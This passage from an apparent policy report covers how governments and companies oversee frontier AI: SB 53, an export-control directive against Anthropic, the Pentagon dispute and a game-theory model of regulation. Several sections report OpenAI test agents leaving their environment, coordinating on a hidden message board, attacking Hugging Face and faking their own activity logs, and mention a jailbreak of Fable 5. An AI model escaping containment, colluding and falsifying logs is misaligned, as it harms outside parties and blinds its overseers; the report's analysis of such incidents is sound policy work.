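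Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. According to the assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from competitors, but a poor one for withholding them from a government that can protect secrets. METR had no legal right to be there and relied on Anthropic's invitation.

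Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the size of the speed-up surprised METR's own team, which follows the field more closely than most people outside the companies. He notes that someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. A government that monitors only released models would probably make the same mistake.

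### Testing before release

Government testers mostly need developers' permission too. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models under voluntary agreements. They can run rival companies' models through the same test, draw on classified knowledge of threats, and publish results without worrying about a launch date. But without a statutory right of access, they can test only the version the developer provides, and only for as long as the developer allows.

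In the United States, President Trump set out a more formal arrangement in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, which instructed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

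Developers can skip the framework's review without breaking any rule, and completing it does not count as government approval in any legal sense. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

In practice, companies may feel less free than this suggests. TechTarget questions whether the review will really be voluntary for developers that hold or want federal contracts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's replies. The firm also expects developers to struggle to contest a designation, because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard.

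The order's scope leaves larger gaps. The test measures cyber capabilities, so the order might not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen. The 30 days also come at the end of development, too late to prevent an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

### Release and later updates

Governments learn most about a model when it is released, largely from what the developer publishes. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and safety tests. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois was the first state to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call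 on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could comply with the California law by announcing that it does essentially nothing about a risk it considers unimportant, and could drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI has a point about detailed rules, but officials who read a framework learn only what the company intends to do. They also need a minimum standard to judge whether that is enough, and an audit to find out whether the company does it.

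Updates are harder for governments to track than releases. A developer must publish another report for a "substantially modified" model. Suppose it releases a model in March and reports that the model can't complete a network attack. In June it doesn't change the parameters, but it connects the model to better software tools and lets it work for three days at a time instead of an hour. The model may now be able to complete the attack. The developer would probably be the first to decide whether these changes were a substantial modification, and the state might not know about them.

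### Incidents

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way. As Arnold and Llerena explain, three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

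The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of this definition. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered it uncertain whether the attack met the definition, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, some 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

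The faked logs make deception much easier to argue, though a court could still find that the attack did not demonstrate enough catastrophic risk. The official gave the state's view before this evidence was public. Arnold and Llerena criticise the definition as circular, because officials often need a report to find out whether the company owed them one. Even a legally required report has to include little more than the date and a short summary.

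Cal OES replied that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible for stolen passwords but less convincing for an agent that escapes from its test environment and attacks another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. These might have been more useful to the state than another reporting rule, since OpenAI itself was slow to understand what had happened. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

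California has since turned to older laws. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The lawsuit could give the state access to internal documents that SB 53 does not require OpenAI to file, but only after the damage has been done and only as fast as the case proceeds.

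### What California could check in its first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a review of SB 53 published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It argues that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had proposed this approach.

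So far California has relied more on trusting companies than on checking what they report. Companies publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, but send their internal-use summaries and incident reports to the state in confidence, so outsiders cannot compare the two. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible committee in the state assembly, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

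In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. From 2029, auditors who check compliance with state AI law must register and meet independence rules. For example, someone who had material responsibility at a company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before working on that audit. Developers still don't have to hire an auditor, although Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit may reduce their legal liability. Newsom then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies.

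### Evaluators who depend on the company

Outside evaluators already do some of this work, on terms the companies set. For their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that the two evaluators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, the public learned much less about what managers knew than about what the agents did.

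In an October 2026 dispute over employees who talk to evaluators, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) describes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared a chilling effect on open disagreement about safety.

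The public evidence does not show who is right. Developers have to protect secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and OpenAI may have had good reasons. But whoever is right, what METR's staff learn depends on what OpenAI allows its employees to tell them. If employees now think they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, evaluators will hear less, even if nobody at the company intended that.

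California law offers these employees only partial protection. SB 53 forbids a developer from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the California Legislature, this protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem. That list does not include outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in.

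### Model progress and legislative speed

METR also produces the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts its doubling time at about 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software.

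SB 53 moved quickly for legislation. According to AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, legislators introduced it on 7 January 2025 and it became law on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, 359 days after its introduction. At METR's current pace, the length of tasks that models can handle would double 3.3 times in that period, growing nearly tenfold. At the seven-month doubling time METR estimated for 2019 to early 2025, it would still grow about threefold. The EU took more than five years, from April 2021 to August 2026, to go from proposing the AI Act to enforcing it against developers of general-purpose models. The original proposal had no rules for such models.

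These figures for task length are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's own range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, and that OpenAI's data on real work inside the company show much slower growth between June and October. If Naam is right, legislators have more time than the trend implies. But a range as wide as 5 to 66 hours gives a regulator little help in deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

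How quickly a law goes out of date also depends on its content. A duty to publish a safety framework applies equally well to a weak model and a strong one. SB 53's definition of an incident aged much faster. The Hugging Face attack exposed its limits less than seven months after the law took effect. Arnold and Llerena therefore want legislators to let agencies update such definitions, so that each surprise doesn't require a new bill. Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws acknowledged in September that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

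### Whether better access would be enough

A government can use reporting duties and inspections to learn what the developer already knows. Some people argue that the problem is structural, because developers themselves do not know what their models can do. OpenAI seems not to have expected its agents to leave their test environment. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had the same internal evidence and were still very uncertain about how to interpret it. If developers discover a model's abilities only through testing or by accident, a regulator cannot write a complete list of forbidden capabilities in advance.

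The usual reply is that other regulators rarely have reliable predictions either. A medicines agency does not know whether a new drug is safe when trials begin, so it allows a small trial and examines the results before deciding whether to allow a larger one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, so it does not have to wait for an operator to report a fault. A similar scheme for AI might require a developer to prove that its test environment is secure before testing a model's hacking skill, and to submit the results before its staff use the model widely. The regulator would decide separately whether to allow public release. Inspectors would have a legal right to see records and interview staff, which the nonprofit evaluator METR does not have.

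This reply is partly persuasive, but a model differs from a drug in ways that would make the scheme harder to run. Volunteers in an early drug trial have agreed to take the risk, whereas an early test of OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had no part in it, so the first approval would have to come before testing. OpenAI's agents also faked parts of their logs, while a drug cannot falsify its own trial results, so inspectors would need records that the models cannot alter.

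Staged approval also needs speed and expertise. A year-long review would outlast three doublings at the pace METR reports. Governments compete with developers for the few people who can do this work. One contributor to the Carnegie review has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Medicines agencies and nuclear regulators can refuse permission, but Executive Order 14409 does not give that power to anyone who reviews a frontier model.

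## Control by the home state: its powers and its reasons to hold back

Ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his administration used an older law to take two frontier models offline. So a home state can act forcefully against a developer even without a licensing system for AI. It is much less certain that it will do so to protect people in other countries, because leaving developers alone is often in its own interest.

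### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cyber security work. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This included its own foreign employees and anyone in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*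 (2026).

Americans were still formally allowed to use both models, but Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable them for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it needs an export licence, without first publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had apparently never used this power before. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services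 in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds require an export, and answering a foreigner's question over the internet is probably not one, because the user never receives the model's parameters. Commerce officials advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

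Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless considers the legal framework at least plausible, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for a cyber attack might count as such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises another possible defence of the directive, based on distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access may therefore give away some of the technology. But the essay considers this defence weak, because the same regulations do not treat the mere possibility of reverse engineering as a release. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers, and the controls ended a week later.

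The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. The government has not published its own assessment. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

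On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks.

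The episode gave the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 some force. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the framework (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

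### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Four months before the directive, the administration had used different powers against the same company. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

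The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply its models without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

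The Pentagon's case is about who controls a military tool. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter a model during an operation, and wrote that the company had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told the military to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious because a commander cannot easily plan around software that might refuse a lawful task, and voters cannot remove a company's executives as they can a government.

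Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. The company's restrictions on military use were contractual. Once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its view, the government was free to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic for criticising the government.

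On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no reasonable basis for thinking Anthropic would do so. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. As evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, she cited an email that Michael sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

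On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this statute is broader, because it covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it in the statute. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

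The rulings differ largely because the statutes are worded differently, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Their findings on why the Pentagon acted are harder to reconcile. The California judge found that it was retaliating for speech, while the majority in Washington found that it acted because of the contract dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

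### National security and the safety of people elsewhere

In both disputes, the United States used its power over a developer to serve its own security. The same tools may be of little use for regulating a developer to protect people in other countries.

Export controls restrict who can access a model, which suits a government worried about a rival's intelligence service. But they would not have prevented the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running the agent itself and no foreigner needed access to it. A rule meant to protect Australians would have had to cover how OpenAI contained and supervised its tests.

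Access controls can also leave foreigners less safe. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days because of the directive. European defenders could no longer use the model to look for flaws in their own systems, whether or not attackers had a similar model.

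The two aims sometimes coincide. Anthropic's new filter applies whether a criminal targets a hospital in Brazil or in Ohio. But Brazil gets this protection as a by-product of American policy, and it has no say if American priorities change. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the purpose of the negotiations as "alignment" with US interests.

In the Pentagon dispute, the home state was trying to remove a developer's restriction on autonomous weapons. People outside the United States would probably have gained the most from that restriction. Even if an elected government should decide whether such limits apply, its interests differ from those of the people its weapons might hit.

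### Why home states hold back

A home state receives much of the benefit from its developers, including profits, jobs, tax and influence, while much of the harm may occur abroad. The Economist reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion. A rule that delays a release by three months imposes a visible cost on companies like these, but nobody can identify the attacks it prevented abroad, such as one on a hospital.

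The government is also a customer. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, while the company and the Pentagon are in court. A state that relies on a model's hacking skill has a reason not to limit that skill or tell other governments how good it is.

Rivalry with China makes officials more cautious about regulation. In August, five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". China's government presumably makes a similar calculation about American models.

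Companies use these concerns in their lobbying. Some technology companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 that had a longer testing period, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. They also criticise a draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting and let developers pay their own evaluators. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. A company that publicly supports regulation may therefore still try to weaken specific rules.

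### A game with two home states

A simple model helps show when these incentives prevail. Suppose states A and B each have one frontier developer, whose business is worth 10 to its home state. Each government decides whether to require thorough testing and secure containment. The numbers are only illustrative.

- Regulating costs a state 2, mainly through delayed releases.
- If only one state regulates, customers worth 3 move from its developer to the other state's developer.
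- An unregulated developer causes harm of 1 in its home state, 3 in the other home state and 6 in the rest of the world.

If only A regulates, for example, A receives 10 − 2 − 3 − 3 = 2 and B receives 10 + 3 − 1 = 12.

| | B regulates | B does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 12 |
| **A does not regulate** | A gets 12, B gets 2 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

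A and B are each better off by 4 if they do not regulate, whatever the other does. So neither regulates and each ends up with 6, although each would have had 8 if both had regulated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The rest of the world loses 12, which neither government takes into account.

In this model, a state will regulate alone only if the harm it prevents at home is greater than the cost of the rules plus the value of the customers it loses. With these numbers, it would spend 5 to prevent 1. Changing the assumptions can change the result:

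| Assumption changed | A's payoff if B regulates (with rules / without) | A's payoff if B does not (with rules / without) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 12 | 2 / 6 | Neither regulates |
| Each unregulated developer costs both home states 6 | 8 / 7 | −1 / −2 | Both regulate |
| One unregulated developer is enough for a disaster that costs each home state 6, and a second adds nothing | 8 / 7 | −1 / 4 | Each regulates only if it expects the other to |
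| Rules cost 0.5 and drive no customers away | 9.5 / 9 | 6.5 / 6 | Both regulate |
| Developers from states without rules lose foreign markets worth 5 | 8 / 7 | 2 / 1 | Both regulate |

Sharing the harm helps only if enough of it falls on the state that could prevent it. If the original harm of 4 to the two home states were split evenly, each would still have to give up 5 to prevent a harm of 2. The disaster case perhaps most resembles an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, either of which could begin with a single careless developer. In that case, each government would want to regulate only if it trusted the other to do the same, so they would most need a way to verify each other's compliance.

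Rules that cost developers little are the easiest to adopt. A duty to report incidents within three days does not delay releases and probably drives away few customers. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that such a rule prevents as much harm as an expensive one. Even if it prevents less, a state still gains as long as the harm prevented at home exceeds the rule's cost.

Market access, by contrast, lets other countries change the home state's calculation. With these payoffs, the markets at stake must be worth more than 4 to outweigh the advantage of having no rules.

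Real states also make these decisions repeatedly. In the original game, a state that breaks a mutual arrangement gains 4 in the first year. If the other state then stops regulating too, the first state loses 2 in every later year. A state gains nothing overall by cheating if it values a payoff next year at least two-thirds as much as the same payoff this year. The arrangement can therefore last, but only if each side quickly notices when the other cheats and there are later rounds in which retaliation matters. A government that expects one year's lead in AI to become permanent will treat the game as if it were played once.

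### Whether the race is as tight as governments think

The weakest assumption in the game is that a state loses customers when it regulates. In support of it, the senators' August letter notes that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after Anthropic suspended its models, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because American models refused to help. The share price is weak evidence because it reflects investors' hopes, not lost customers. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence, but there the safeguards blocked legitimate defensive work, which a requirement to test models securely before release would not necessarily do.

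The senators complained that the government had acted secretly and unpredictably, but they did not conclude that it should leave developers alone. A bank will hesitate to build its fraud detection on a model that might suddenly become unavailable, and clear public standards would reassure it. In the original game, regulation drove away customers worth 3 to a state's developer. If it instead attracted customers worth 2, each state would regulate regardless of what the other did.

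Some developers seem to agree. After the June episode, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Their support weakens the claim that any regulation would ruin the industry, but it does not prove that the rules are good, since large companies may like rules partly because smaller rivals would struggle to afford them.

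After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, the two governments said they would reopen talks on AI safety, which had been paused since 2024, so the United States and China are not committed to a race without limits either. The objection that officials exaggerate the harm of modest rules is therefore probably right. It is less convincing for rules that would hold back a leading model for many months, because a competitor could use that time to catch up.

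### States without a frontier developer

Most governments have no developer to regulate and depend on models from the United States or China. The EU's brief access to Mythos shows how quickly a home state can cut off their access. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, asked in an interview with The Economist whether a country's factories would still run if America withdrew its models and data centres. A threat to withdraw AI gives the home state more leverage over countries that use it more widely.

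Chinese models offer an alternative, but China is preparing similar powers. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's letter did apply to remote access. China also published its draft list, whereas Lutnick wrote privately to one company.

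The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must still register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. A country that relies on Chinese open-weight models could keep the copies it has already downloaded but might not get the next generation.

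Most states cannot realistically build a national competitor. The Economist considers a state-backed attempt to catch up with the American leaders doomed, because those companies have raised so much money and governments have a poor record with such projects. It recommends building data centres instead, which would let a country run open-weight models if it lost access to the best closed ones. Many countries are slow to build them. A data centre's average wait for an electricity connection is two years in the United States, three in Britain and India, and three and a half in South Korea and Germany.

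Hosting a data centre gives a country only limited control over the closed models that run there. If an American company runs Claude or GPT on servers in Munich, Germany can seize the building, but the company still has to obey an American order to stop serving foreigners. Germany would then have powerful computers but no frontier model to run on them. The Economist suggests that countries might agree to host data centres in return for access to the same models as Americans get. Such a promise would be worth having, but a company can't guarantee that its government will never intervene.

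The AI powers also depend on a few other countries. Taiwan makes advanced chips, South Korea makes memory chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to chip production. Other countries have leverage as buyers, because developers need revenue to justify their investments and so have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting off foreign customers.

In Chatham House's view, middle powers can either align with one of the two powers or act together. Aligning may bring early access and investment, but it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. For joint action, Chatham House proposes that middle powers strengthen their existing network for sharing information about AI risks, negotiate with developers as a bloc, and set up emergency channels in places such as Switzerland, Singapore or the United Kingdom.

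In the game, countries gain leverage by forming a bloc. Suppose that three countries each have a market worth 2 to a foreign developer, and that a threat to exclude the developer will persuade its home state to regulate only if the threatened loss is more than 4. No country could make a large enough threat alone, but together they could threaten a loss of 6. Each would be tempted to stay out of the bloc to keep its access to the newest models, however, and if one did, the other two could threaten a loss of only 4, which would not be enough. The home state could encourage defection by offering early access to the first country to leave the bloc.

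## Norms that companies accept for themselves

Where no state has made a rule for developers, or none can enforce one, other standards may still apply. International bodies such as the UN expect certain things of every company, whether or not the company agrees. Companies also make public promises. Often there is no standard, and a company decides for itself what to do. These differences matter to anyone with a complaint, because a company cannot cancel an expectation set by the UN, but it can withdraw a promise, and it can reverse a decision without explaining itself.

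### The responsibility to respect human rights

The best-known international standard addressed to companies is the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted them as the UN's special representative on the subject. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people within their territory or jurisdiction from human rights abuses by others, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights by avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm they are involved in. Both should help victims obtain a remedy.

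The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights restate duties that states already have under human rights treaties, but the responsibility they assign to companies is not binding law. John Ruggie, who drafted them, chose the word "responsibility" over "duty" to mark the difference. The UN Human Rights Council, which endorsed the principles, cannot legislate, and their text rules out any reading that would create new obligations under international law. A 2003 UN draft would have placed human rights obligations directly on companies, but the UN Commission on Human Rights declared in 2004 that the draft had no legal standing. States set up a group in 2014 to negotiate a binding treaty but had not agreed on one a decade later.

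To meet its responsibility, a company should carry out "human rights due diligence", a management routine in which it looks for ways its work could harm people's rights, changes its plans accordingly, checks whether the changes worked and tells outsiders what it did. For example, before giving an agent access to the open internet, a developer would ask whose systems the agent might enter and how to warn their owners. "Due diligence" has a different meaning when it refers to a state's duty to prevent harm across borders. The company's responsibility applies even if its home state does nothing, which makes it relevant to frontier AI.

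The Principles fit some AI incidents better than others. If an agent shuts down a hospital's network, patients' rights to life and health are plainly at stake. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal is harder to describe as a human rights abuse, because the agent apparently reached no personal data and the injured party was a government, which does not have human rights.

No UN court hears complaints against companies under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The OECD, a group of mostly rich states, has similar guidelines for multinational companies. Each participating government runs an office that takes complaints and offers mediation, which companies can decline. The United States, France and Australia take part, but China does not.

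### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing the most severe risks of its models. The company typically sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests its models against them, and promises certain safeguards for any model that crosses one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, which has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For these models, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

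Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. All twelve included safeguards on release, and eleven covered theft of a model's parameters. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

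The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so it could keep its Seoul promise by raising a threshold. Even if the company is honest, the tests may be inconclusive. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards against weapons misuse in May 2025 but, more than nine months later and despite a randomised controlled trial, still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

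Frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties. Its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

### How far companies kept their 2023 promises

The Biden administration obtained eight commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how far the sixteen companies had kept them (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

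They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. The promise to protect unreleased model parameters, for instance, became three questions about cyber security, insider threats and limits on staff access. A company scored 1 on a question if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. This produced 480 scores.

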